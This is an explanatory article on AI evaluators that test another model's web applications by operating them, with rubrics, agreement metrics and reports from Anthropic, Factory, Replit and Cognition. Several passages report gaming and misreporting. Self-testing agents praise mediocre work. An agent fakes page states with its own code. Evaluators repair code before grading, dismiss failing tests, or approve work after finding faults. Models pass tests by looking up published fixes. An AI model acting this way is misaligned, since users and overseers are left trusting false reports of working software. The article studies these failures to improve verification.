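# Independent AI evaluators that test another model's work by using it

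## What a separate evaluator does

A separate AI evaluator is a language model that judges another model's work by using it. The work is typically a web application, which the other model, called the generator, writes from a user's instructions. The evaluator opens the application in a browser, tries its features and returns a verdict with reasons. Coding models now build whole applications for people who cannot program, and those people have no easy way to check whether the result works. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing has therefore become the bottleneck in web development.

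Suppose a user asks for a page where office staff can reserve meeting rooms. The generator writes the code and reports that the page is finished. The evaluator opens the page, reserves Room A for Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00, and sees a confirmation. It then tries to reserve the same room from 10:30 to 11:30 that day. If the page confirms this overlapping booking too, the evaluator rejects the work and records what it did and saw. Kong and colleagues use the rule against double booking as an example of a constraint that users expect but seldom write into their instructions. A generator that builds only what the instructions list can therefore deliver a page that looks complete but allows double bookings.

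A program called the harness connects the two models. It gives them tools, passes files between them and controls which one acts next. Each model has a context window, the amount of text and images it can take into account at one time. By the end of the job, the generator's window holds the request, the code, its plans and its reasons for thinking the page is done. An evaluator normally starts with a fresh context, a new session that contains none of the generator's conversation or reasoning. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a service in which a grader scores an agent's files, says the purpose is to keep the agent's implementation choices from influencing the grader. After a rejection, that service returns the grader's explanation to the agent for another attempt, with a default limit of three rounds and a maximum of twenty.

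A separate evaluator has its own session and instructions. It may well be the same model as the one whose work it tests, as in Anthropic's three-agent harness, which used Claude models in every role.

### Criteria and rubrics

An acceptance criterion is a stated condition, checkable by a test, that the work must meet. "Bookings work properly" is too vague to serve as one, because two testers could read it differently and both be right. Kong and colleagues write each test item as a description, an action and an expected outcome. *GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark for agents that explore apps in search of defects, has a slightly different form: a precondition, a trigger condition and the expected evidence. The precondition earns its place in the booking case, since nothing can overlap until a first booking exists:

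- **Precondition:** Room A has a booking on Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00.
- **Trigger:** a second user requests Room A on Tuesday from 10:30 to 11:30.
- **Expected evidence:** the page shows a refusal, and after a reload the calendar still lists only the first booking.

The reload catches a page that displays an error message but still stores the booking. This criterion is not enough, because a page that refused any second request would satisfy it. The evaluator should also request Room A from 11:00 to 12:00 and check that the page accepts the booking. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for developers, also recommends testing both the cases where a behavior should occur and the cases where it should not.

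A rubric is a list or tree of criteria together with rules for turning them into a score. The rules can matter as much as the criteria. Some rubrics require every criterion to pass, while others add up weighted points and compare the total with a threshold. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests how well models build web applications, and it passes a workflow when at least 90% of its substeps succeed. A booking workflow with ten substeps would pass even if its only failure was accepting an overlapping request, but it would fail if the rubric required every substep to succeed.

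The evaluator receives written instructions. In *LiveEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark for web generation, these contain the application's address, the rubric and a list of permitted tools. For each rubric item, the evaluator must submit a verdict, a short reason and concrete evidence, such as a change it observed on the page. The evidence lets someone else repeat the test.

### How a model operates a browser

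A language model produces text, so it needs an automation tool, such as the widely used Playwright, to turn that text into clicks and keystrokes. Playwright can describe a page to the model as a text list of headings, boxes and buttons, each with a short reference. On the booking page, the box for the start time might be e5 and the "Reserve" button e10. The model sends one command to type "10:30" into e5 and another to click e10. Playwright performs each action and returns an updated list, which should include a refusal or a confirmation after the click. A model can also work from images, as with Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, where it receives a screenshot and replies with the coordinates of the point to click. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supports both methods. The cycle of action and result repeats until the model has enough to reach a verdict. The record of what it did and saw is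 its trajectory.

Tests can interfere with each other. If one test leaves Room A booked on Tuesday morning, a later test that tries to make an ordinary booking for the same time will be refused, and the evaluator may report a defect that does not exist. *Vibe Code Bench* guards against this by giving each workflow a new browser session and account names and data values that no other workflow uses.

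### Other ways to check the same page

Programmers have long relied on unit tests, short programs that call one piece of code with known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. A unit test could confirm that the function for detecting overlaps returns "true" for 10:00–11:00 and 10:30–11:30. It would run almost instantly and give the same answer every time. But the page can be broken even when the function is correct, for instance because the "Reserve" button never calls it. Unit tests are also hard to write in advance, because two generators will name and arrange their functions differently. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the page itself, since any booking page must offer some way to choose a room and a time. Anthropic's guide lists the main drawbacks of model-based graders, including this kind of evaluator: they cost more than code, their verdicts vary from run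 to run, and developers have to calibrate them against human judgment.

In static evaluation, a model judges a page by reading its source code or looking at a few fixed screenshots. This takes fewer resources than interactive evaluation, in which the evaluator runs and operates the program, but the model has to predict what the page would do. Reading another agent's account of its work has a similar weakness. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, a travel agent program may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

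*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better models judge an agent's work when they can inspect the environment it worked in. Models judged whether agents had succeeded, using 516 records of web research, file and database work, and office tasks. The same model judged once from the record alone and once with tools for inspecting the environment. Performance was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a judge passes failed work or fails successful work. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the records alone. None of the tasks involved testing a newly built application, so the gain may be larger or smaller there.

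The generator can open its own page and try it, but Anthropic reported that agents evaluating their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator also tended to rate work generously, but developers found it much easier to make that evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Anthropic was describing its own system and did not provide measurements of the difference.

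### Wrong verdicts and how studies count them

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, it accepts work that does not meet the criterion, and a broken page goes into use. It might, for example, make one booking, see the confirmation and stop. Kong and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to default to "pass" when they saw no explicit evidence of a fault. In a false fail, the evaluator rejects work that meets the criterion, and the generator may break a working page by trying to repair it. This might happen if the page takes two seconds to display its refusal and the evaluator checks after one. Kong and colleagues also saw models mistake slow rendering for defects.

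The following numbers are invented. Careful human testers have settled the truth about 100 criteria, and the evaluator has given a verdict on each.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| Criterion not met | 8 (false passes) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The evaluator agrees with the testers on 88 of the 100. That sounds good until one notices that an evaluator that accepted everything, without opening a single page, would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

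kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Here it is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 0.704, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), about 0.59. The evaluator that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Precision and recall describe one class of verdict, which researchers label "positive". Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of real positives that the evaluator finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If "positive" means a working feature, the evaluator in the table has a precision of 76/84 (90%), a recall of 76/80 (95%) and an F1 of 93%. If "positive" means a defect, the same verdicts give a precision of 12/16 (75%), a recall of 12/20 (60%) and an F1 of 67%.

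Studies differ on whether "positive" means a defect or a success. Kong and colleagues count a defect as positive, so their false positive is a false alarm about a feature that works. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts success as positive, which makes its false positive a false pass. A low false positive rate is good in both papers, but the rates measure opposite errors. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid the ambiguity, and kappa is the same under either convention.

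Precision also depends on how much of the work is broken. The evaluator in the table wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria and wrongly accepts 40% of unmet ones. If half of the criteria were unmet instead of a fifth, its precision on defects would rise from 75% to 92% with the same error rates.

How high kappa should be depends on how much people agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that judges recorded browser sessions without using the website itself. On one set of 106 sessions, kappa for whether the task had succeeded was 0.53 to 0.57 between human annotators and 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels. A kappa near 0.6 may therefore be close to the highest a verifier can reach against such labels.

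In the same study, switching a judge to a newer model reduced one kind of error but increased the other. On a different set of 140 sessions, the researchers replaced an older judge's model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2. False passes fell from 45% of the failed sessions to 10%, but false fails rose from 24% of the successful ones to 44%. Kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43, so the false pass rate alone would overstate the improvement.

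### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Anthropic's harness was inspired by generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images of faces, for example, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart more reliably and adjusts the generator to fool it. The generator learns from gradients, which are numbers calculated through the discriminator. They show how a small change to each of the generator's internal settings would affect the discriminator's estimate.

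Like a generative adversarial network, a system with a separate evaluator has one model make the work and another judge it, but the two approaches share little of the mathematics. Developers usually do not train the evaluator against the generator, and it is not rewarded when the generator fails. It compares the work with written criteria, whereas a discriminator learns from real examples. It returns a critique in ordinary language, such as "Room A accepted a second booking for 10:30 on Tuesday." The generator reads this and edits the code, and neither model's internal settings change. Anthropic's evaluator improved because a developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions by hand.

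## Reports from systems built with a separate evaluator

The most detailed public account of a working evaluator is *Harness design for long-running application development*, by Prithvi Rajasekaran (2026), a member of Anthropic's Labs team. It describes a loop that designs web pages and then the three-agent harness mentioned above, which builds whole applications from a sentence or two. Other companies have described similar products. In nearly all these reports, people describe systems they built themselves, usually based on a few runs. The reports explain well how such a system operates and what sort of fault an evaluator can catch, but hardly anyone tried to measure how much of the final quality is due to the evaluator, which is harder to determine.

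### The web-design loop

Rajasekaran began with design because agents' habit of praising their own work was most obvious there. Without guidance, Claude tended to produce pages that worked but looked generic. Beauty is hard to judge consistently, so Rajasekaran broke it into four criteria. Design quality measured whether colors, type, layout and images combined into a whole with a distinct mood. Originality required signs of deliberate choice, so pages failed if they used stock components or showed telltale signs of AI generation, such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered details such as spacing and contrast. Functionality measured whether a visitor could find the main actions and complete a task without guessing. Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two.

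These criteria are looser than the acceptance criteria described earlier, since two careful testers could easily disagree about originality. Rajasekaran made the scores more consistent by giving the evaluator examples with detailed marks, so the evaluator was in effect applying one person's taste.

Each round starts with the generator writing or revising a page. The evaluator opens it through Playwright, moves around it, takes screenshots, scores each criterion and writes a critique. The generator reads the critique and must then refine the design if the scores are going up, or drop it for a different look if they are not. Rajasekaran ran between 5 and 15 rounds per page. A full run could last four hours because operating a live page takes time.

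In the best-known example, Rajasekaran asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a clean, dark landing page that was polished but predictable. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls. Visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling. Rajasekaran had not seen a leap like that from a single pass by a model.

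This is one example, which Rajasekaran picked because it was striking, and the instruction to choose between refining and restarting may also have contributed to the result. Two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, Prabaker and Wilson, saw similar restarts in later experiments. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), they report that agents discarded substantial work when their scores stopped improving, and that an evaluator could explicitly ask for a fresh start. Prabaker and Wilson had expected the agents to give up and pass the work along.

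Scores generally rose over the rounds and then leveled off. Later pages tended to be better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also grew more complicated as the generator responded to criticism.

The generator also had the four criteria, and even its first draft, written before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without such guidance. Part of the gain therefore came from telling the generator what good work looks like, which takes little effort and needs no evaluator. Isolating the effect of feedback would require comparing the later rounds with the first draft, but Rajasekaran offers only a general impression of how they compare. A line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" also had the side effect of pushing the pages toward a similar look.

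### Building whole applications

Applications built with Anthropic's earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when somebody used them. Prabaker and Wilson describe one of these harnesses, in which the coding agent itself tested each feature in a browser and marked it as passing. The new harness had a planner, a generator and an evaluator, so the agent that built a feature no longer decided whether it passed. Rajasekaran ran the first version on Claude Opus 4.5.

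The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about what the product should do and to leave the programming details open, because a technical mistake in the specification would carry into everything built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a sprint contract. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator checks that this is the right thing to build, and according to Prabaker and Wilson it also objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. They go back and forth until they agree, and the generator writes no code before then. The contract supplies details that the planner deliberately leaves out. For example, a specification may call for a level editor without defining what a working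 one does. In one run, the contract for the level editor sprint had 27 criteria.

The two agents communicate through files. One writes a file, and the other replies in the same file or in a new one.

When the generator has finished a sprint and checked its own work, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server's interfaces and the state of the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score, and a sprint that falls below any one of them fails, so good looks cannot make up for a broken feature. The generator gets a report of what went wrong. Rajasekaran gives three findings from a program for making video games:

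| Criterion in the contract | What happened | Cause the evaluator gave |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging with the fill tool fills a rectangle with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended | The fill function existed, but releasing the mouse did not trigger it properly |
| The user can select and delete a placed spawn point, where a character enters the game | The Delete key did not work | The code required two values, and clicking set only one of them |
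| The user can reorder animation frames through the server's interface | The server returned an error | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number |

The last fault is a good argument for running the program, since Prabaker and Wilson say the code had passed its unit tests. The report on the Delete key gives the file, the line number and a corrected condition, so the evaluator must have read the source code as well as used the application. These details make the report easy to act on. But because the evaluator did both, we can't tell from this harness how much each contributed.

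The evaluator had its own context, instructions and job, separate from the generator's, but helping to settle the contract had exposed it to the generator's plans. Rajasekaran also ran the agents without resetting them between sprints, relying on automatic summaries when a context filled up. The evaluator therefore presumably judged later sprints with some record of its earlier exchanges with the generator.

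### The game maker with and without the harness

Rajasekaran gave the full harness and a single agent the same prompt, which was to build a tool for making two-dimensional retro games. The tool had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up a game's characters and objects), character behaviors and a mode for playing the game. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200.

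The single agent's application looked plausible at first. It wasted a lot of space, but the editors were there, and the characters appeared on screen in play mode. However, nothing responded to the keyboard. The connection between the characters and the part of the program that runs the game was broken, and nothing in the interface indicated where. Pressing an arrow key was enough to reveal the fault, which a screenshot would not have shown.

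In the harness run, the planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation, links for sharing games and an AI assistant for designing levels. The finished application was more polished, and the games could be played. Rajasekaran still found faults that the evaluator had let through. The player's character overlapped with a platform when it landed, and a wall too high to jump left the player stuck in one level. The application also had small layout problems, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. These faults remained even though the evaluator's instructions had been rewritten several times, because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

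The comparison is weak evidence for separate evaluators. It consists of one run of each system, and the harness differed from the single agent in having a planner, sprints and contracts as well as an evaluator. The harness also attempted a much larger product and cost far more. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to keep testing and repairing its own work for six hours. The article reports neither. The person who built the harness also judged the results, knowing which application had come from it. This matters for the verdict on polish, but hardly for the broken play mode, which anyone could quickly confirm. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment, not as an efficient way to build an application.

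### A stronger model and a simpler harness

The first harness was slow and bulky. Rajasekaran set out to simplify it, reasoning that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that such assumptions go out of date. Rajasekaran first cut a great deal at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and there was good reason to think it would need less support than Opus 4.5.

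The sprints were removed first because the new model could build coherently for more than two hours without anyone dividing up the work. The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but now tested the application at the end of a build instead of after every sprint.

Rajasekaran tried the simpler harness on a one-line request for a full music-production program that runs in the browser. The run took almost four hours:

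| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First test | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second test | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third test | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The evaluator's three tests cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. Most of the added cost came from acting on its reports, which took another $42.77 of building. Without the evaluator, the run would have ended after the first build, at $71.54, so testing and repair raised the cost by about three quarters.

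In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but listed basic functions that were displayed and could not be used. Users could not drag clips of sound along the timeline, and the program lacked the panels for playing instruments and the graphical effects editors that the specification called for. After the second build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone, and that users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. Rajasekaran does not say whether the third build fixed all of these problems. The finished program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by giving instructions to its built-in agent.

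The music was poor. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the tempo control worked but could not tell whether the song was good. More rounds of testing would not have helped, because an evaluator can only enforce criteria it can check with its tools.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator's value depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the generator does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the builds were near that limit, and the evaluator caught meaningful faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more reliably alone, so the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks well within its limit, though it still helped on harder parts of a build. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on Rajasekaran's reading of the results as he removed parts of the harness. The article doesn't compare defect counts with and without an evaluator for either model, or include a single-agent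 run of the music program. The conclusion is also hard to apply, because a developer can know that a generator is reliable on a kind of task only if someone has tested its work on such tasks, and a run of clean reports from an evaluator is one way to find out.

The history of the simplification is a little uncertain because two accounts disagree about when the model stopped rushing its work as its context filled up. The earlier harness restarted its agents regularly because of this tendency. Rajasekaran writes that Opus 4.5 had largely lost it, but Prabaker and Wilson say in their talk that Opus 4.5 still had it and Opus 4.6 did not.

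### Fresh graders in commercial products

Anthropic also sells a simpler arrangement, the grading service described earlier, as Outcomes. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain in *Outcomes*, a worked example for developers, that the service starts a new grader after each draft from the writer, the agent that produces the file. The grader has the same model and tools as the writer, so it shares any blind spots the model has, but it sees only the rubric and the finished file. It is more separate than Rajasekaran's evaluator because it never negotiates with the writer and has no memory of earlier rounds.

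In their example, the writer drafted a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. One criterion required a charging company's profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the official filing. The grader rejected the first draft because it took EVgo's losses from a news article. It rejected the second because the cited page, though on the US securities regulator's website, was only a press release attached to a filing. It accepted the third draft, which cited the annual report. The process took 13 minutes.

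Nowicki and Bhat present this as a success, and the second rejection is impressive, but the acceptance looks like a false pass. The run's log is from May 2026, and the accepted figure is EVgo's loss for 2024. Listed American companies report every quarter, so the 2024 report cannot have been the most recent. In three rounds, the grader raised the document type twice but never mentioned the date, so it overlooked half of a criterion despite having a fresh context.

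Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes succeeded more often than agents in a standard prompting loop, by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on hard problems. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or say whether the standard loop had as many attempts or as large a spending budget. In November, Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) still cited the ten-point gain and said it came from tests of structured file generation. The result may therefore not carry over to applications that someone has to operate.

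Factory, a company that sells coding agents, applies fresh testers to whole applications. *How Missions Work* (Luan, 2026) describes a system in which a lead agent questions the user and then writes a checklist of testable statements before deciding on any features. A checklist written afterwards would reflect the implementation the agent had already planned. Each statement specifies the evidence that will settle it, which for a successful login is a screenshot and a record of the server accepting the request. Other agents, called workers, then build the features. Unlike the generator in Rajasekaran's harness, the workers don't help write the tests for their own work.

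After each group of features, new agents check the work. Scrutiny validators read the code and the worker's trajectory, so they could absorb the worker's assumptions. User-testing validators operate the program as a user would, without inspecting the code, and are as separate from the builder as one session can be from another. Both kinds only report to the lead agent, which assigns the repairs to new workers. Alvoeiro, a colleague of Luan's, adds in the talk *The Multi-Agent Architecture That Actually Ships* that customers can use another company's model for validation to reduce the risk of shared biases.

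Luan reports that one project, a copy of the workplace chat program Slack, took 16.5 hours, 37% of which was validation. In the music-program run, the evaluator's tests took 11% of the time. Alvoeiro says that much of the time in such projects is spent waiting for the live application. None of the six stages of the Slack project passed its first validation. Only two had passed by the end of the third round, and all six had passed after the fourth. The validators raised 81 issues and classed 65 as blocking. The lead agent added 21 repair jobs to the original 40 features.

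These numbers show that the validators did not approve work automatically, but not how accurate their judgments were. Luan does not report that anyone checked how many of the 81 issues were real faults, or how many faults remained in the finished program. The project's tests ran 89% of the code's statements, but a test can run a statement without checking that the feature works. Luan also gives no figures for the same project without validators. Factory's documentation lists the choice of validation strategy among its open questions.

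### Builders that test their own work

Some products test in a browser without a separate evaluator, including Replit's Agent, which builds applications for people who often cannot program. Replit had good reason to add testing, since more than 30% of individual features in its internal evaluations were broken when the Agent first generated them, according to ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of industry case studies.

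With App Testing switched on, Replit's Agent opens the application in a browser, clicks through it, enters made-up data and fixes the problems it finds. Replit says the Agent tests itself, and does so when it decides enough has changed to justify a test. A change that the Agent wrongly treats as minor may therefore go untested, whereas Rajasekaran's generator could not finish a sprint without a test.

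Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, also tests its own changes. *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (Pesok, 2026) reports that early versions strayed into unrelated parts of the product or missed the behavior the change was supposed to affect. Devin now reads the code and writes a test plan before testing. It also notes what it expects to see just before each action, which has made it less likely to explain away a surprising result as a pass. Without intervention, it sometimes ran its own code in the browser to produce the desired state instead of clicking through the page. It could also miss a brief notification that appeared between two screenshots.

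A separate evaluator might have the same problems. Any tester that relies on screenshots can miss a brief notification, and Rajasekaran's evaluator also explained away faults, even though it had not written the code. Pesok does not compare Devin with a separate tester, so it is unclear whether the safeguards make Devin's testing as reliable as a separate tester's.

The tester most distant from the builder in these reports is described in a second-hand account. *Let the second agent break what the first one built* (Vonk, 2026) retells a video in which Nate Herk built a paid web application in one working day in August. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote it, with the newer model Claude Fable 5 as planner. Herk then told Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, to click every button, upload junk and look for flaws. Codex found two faults serious enough to block the launch and many smaller ones, so testing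 was still necessary even with a newer model doing the planning. Codex afterwards repaired the faults it had found, which made it a builder as well.

Herk did not try a second Claude session as the tester, so we can't tell whether using a different company's model made the difference. A fresh session of the same model can find serious faults. In Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline*, a developer describes a security hole that would have let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in a request. A second instance of the model that wrote the code found the hole by reviewing the code, not by using the application.

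## Theoretical arguments for and against separation

The reports from working systems do not establish how much a separate evaluator adds, but there are general reasons to expect it to help. Most of these reasons rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, which is now disputed for coding agents.

### Is checking easier than making?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether the site is working. This is close to what an evaluator does when it tests a model's work by using it. But checking isn't always easier. Wei's exceptions include the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to calculate, and an essay, where checking every statement can take longer than writing it. An answer key or a good set of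 tests makes each new solution quick to judge. Acceptance criteria help an evaluator in the same way, though someone has to write them first.

A model can be good at checking something it cannot make, at least when the rule is exact. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small language models that learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid ones.

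Web applications are less favorable to the checker. A request for a booking page has a huge number of acceptable answers, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this makes generation easier. The generator needs only one good answer, while the checker has to judge any answer it receives, including borderline ones. It is also often easy to show that a program is faulty but very hard to show that it is correct. A rule against double booking, for example, must hold for every possible pair of requests. One overlapping booking that goes through proves the page is broken, but a hundred refusals do not prove it works, because it might fail only when two people press "Reserve" in the same second.

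*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that coding agents can now write sophisticated programs more easily than those programs can be reliably checked. The main reason it gives is that people never fully specify what they want, and often can't until they see something wrong. Someone who asks for a booking page may not think of recurring meetings until the page mishandles one. Every test or rubric is therefore only a measurable proxy for what the user wants, and a program can satisfy the proxy without satisfying the user.

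The team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. The theorem adds little here, because an evaluator only has to judge one program against a list of criteria. The point about users' unstated wishes is much stronger, but it applies to the generator too, because building a page that meets an unstated wish is no easier than checking for it. Unstated wishes are still a good reason to doubt that a passing page will satisfy the user.

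Six months earlier, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI had argued the opposite in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). Their model reviews code changes and can read and run the whole codebase. They argued that writing a correct change takes a broad search, while refuting a wrong one usually takes a few targeted checks. To test this, they collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the generator's budget, it found a large share of the serious problems. However, as the budget shrank, its recall dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test included only known problems, so it could not measure how many faults everyone had missed.

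These two positions are more compatible than they look. The Qwen Team compares writing a *plausible* program with verifying it reliably, whereas Trębacz and colleagues compare writing a *correct* change with finding a fault in a bad one. It can be easy to write a plausible program, fairly easy to find a fault in it, and hard to write a fully correct one or to certify that someone else's is correct. An evaluator is useful if it can find faults easily, even if it cannot certify correctness.

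How much work a check takes depends on the task the evaluator gets. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, warns that a checker asked to solve the whole problem again may add a second chain of errors. Its checkers instead receive one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement that applies. A contract of 27 narrow criteria similarly limits what the evaluator of a web application has to judge. A specific fault report also makes the next check easier. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that people find it much easier to judge whether a reported bug is real than to find the bug themselves.

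Whether models are better at checking work than producing it probably depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on factual questions, cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a standard question set, and another in which models were better at generating answers than checking them.

### Three requirements for a good check

The Qwen Team judges any method of checking by three qualities. *Scalability* is whether the method is cheap enough to use as often as needed. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intent it captures. *Robustness* is whether its verdicts hold up on varied and adversarial work, including work from a generator that is getting better at satisfying it. The team argues that the common methods have only two of these qualities each:

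| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No | Fairly | They cover only a thin layer of what the user wants |
| Model as judge | Yes | Yes | No | A stronger generator learns to exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes | There are too few experts, and they are slow |

The table is a useful guide, but its entries are matters of degree. Unit tests are only fairly robust, since the team caught models passing them by looking up the published fix. A model that operates the application should be harder to fool than one that reads the code, because it observes what the page does, but it can still choose poor tests.

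The team also had training in mind, where a checker has to grade a huge number of attempts by a model that is adapting to its scores. Someone who wants one good booking page needs much less from a checker, because a test that costs a few dollars is affordable, an expert can review the final version, and the generator gets only a few chances to exploit a weakness. All three qualities still matter, but falling short on one is less serious.

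### Severity without timidity

A builder has to commit to a design and attempt features that may not work at first, while a tester should assume that the features are broken. If one agent does both jobs, an instruction to doubt everything may lead it to drop anything it is unsure of. With separate agents, a developer can make the tester harsher without changing the builder's instructions.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a formal target for how strict a proof-checking program should be. The program should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects below a small limit. Without that limit, an evaluator could avoid every false pass by rejecting everything.

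This argument is plausible and fits Rajasekaran's finding at Anthropic that a separate evaluator was easier to make skeptical than a generator. But the separation can be incomplete, because the generator reads the evaluator's reports and may switch to simpler features after several harsh ones. If the generator also helps write the contract, it can commit to less from the start.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes the acceptance criteria using only the user's task and information about the starting files. It never sees the finished work or the generator's account of it, so the generator cannot narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". Another agent then looks for criteria that are too weak or that would reject correct work. The models propose and run the checks, but an ordinary program computes the verdict, and a check that crashes or proves nothing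 never counts as a pass. These rules make the evaluator strict without depending on how skeptical its models are, but they do not help if the criteria omit something the user wanted.

Running an evaluator in a separate session does not guarantee that it will only evaluate. The Qwen Team saw evaluators repair the generator's code before grading it, and dismiss failing tests by claiming that the generator's alternative was acceptable.

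### A worked example with 27 criteria

The last argument for separation is that a second judge notices things the builder missed. Suppose a build has 27 criteria, as many as the level-editor contract in Anthropic's harness, and that 6 are truly unmet. The evaluator catches each defect with probability 0.7 and wrongly fails each working feature with probability 0.05. These rates are invented. On average:

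- It catches 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 defects.
- It misses the other 1.8.
- It raises 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 false alarms.

If the checks are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another, the chance of catching all six defects is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. One round of testing will therefore usually miss at least one defect, even though the evaluator is right about most criteria.

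Suppose the build has no faults and a single failed criterion is enough to reject it. With 27 criteria and an independent 5% chance of a false fail on each, the chance of at least one false fail is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. If each round gives fresh verdicts, about 42% of perfect builds would fail all three rounds. To reject only 10% of perfect builds in a single round, the evaluator would need a false fail rate of about 0.4% per criterion.

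A looser rule that let a build pass with up to two failed criteria would lower the chance of rejecting a perfect build to about 15%. But a build with two real defects could then pass even if the evaluator caught both.

The 12% and 75% figures assume that errors on different checks are independent, though the averages do not. Real checks are often linked. For instance, an evaluator that fails to log in may mark every criterion that needs an account as failed. In the extreme case, where all its false alarms occur together, it would reject a perfect build only 5% of the time.

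Independence between the evaluator and the *generator* matters more. A generator that tests its own page will have repaired the defects it noticed, so the six that remain are ones it overlooked. If the evaluator runs on the same model, it may never notice some of them either. Suppose it still catches each of the others with probability 0.7:

| Defects that both overlook | Expected caught | Expected missed | Real faults as a share of expected reports |
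|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 57% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

False alarms stay at 1.05 in every row. As the shared blind spots grow, the evaluator finds fewer real faults, so false alarms make up a larger proportion of the faults the generator is told to fix.

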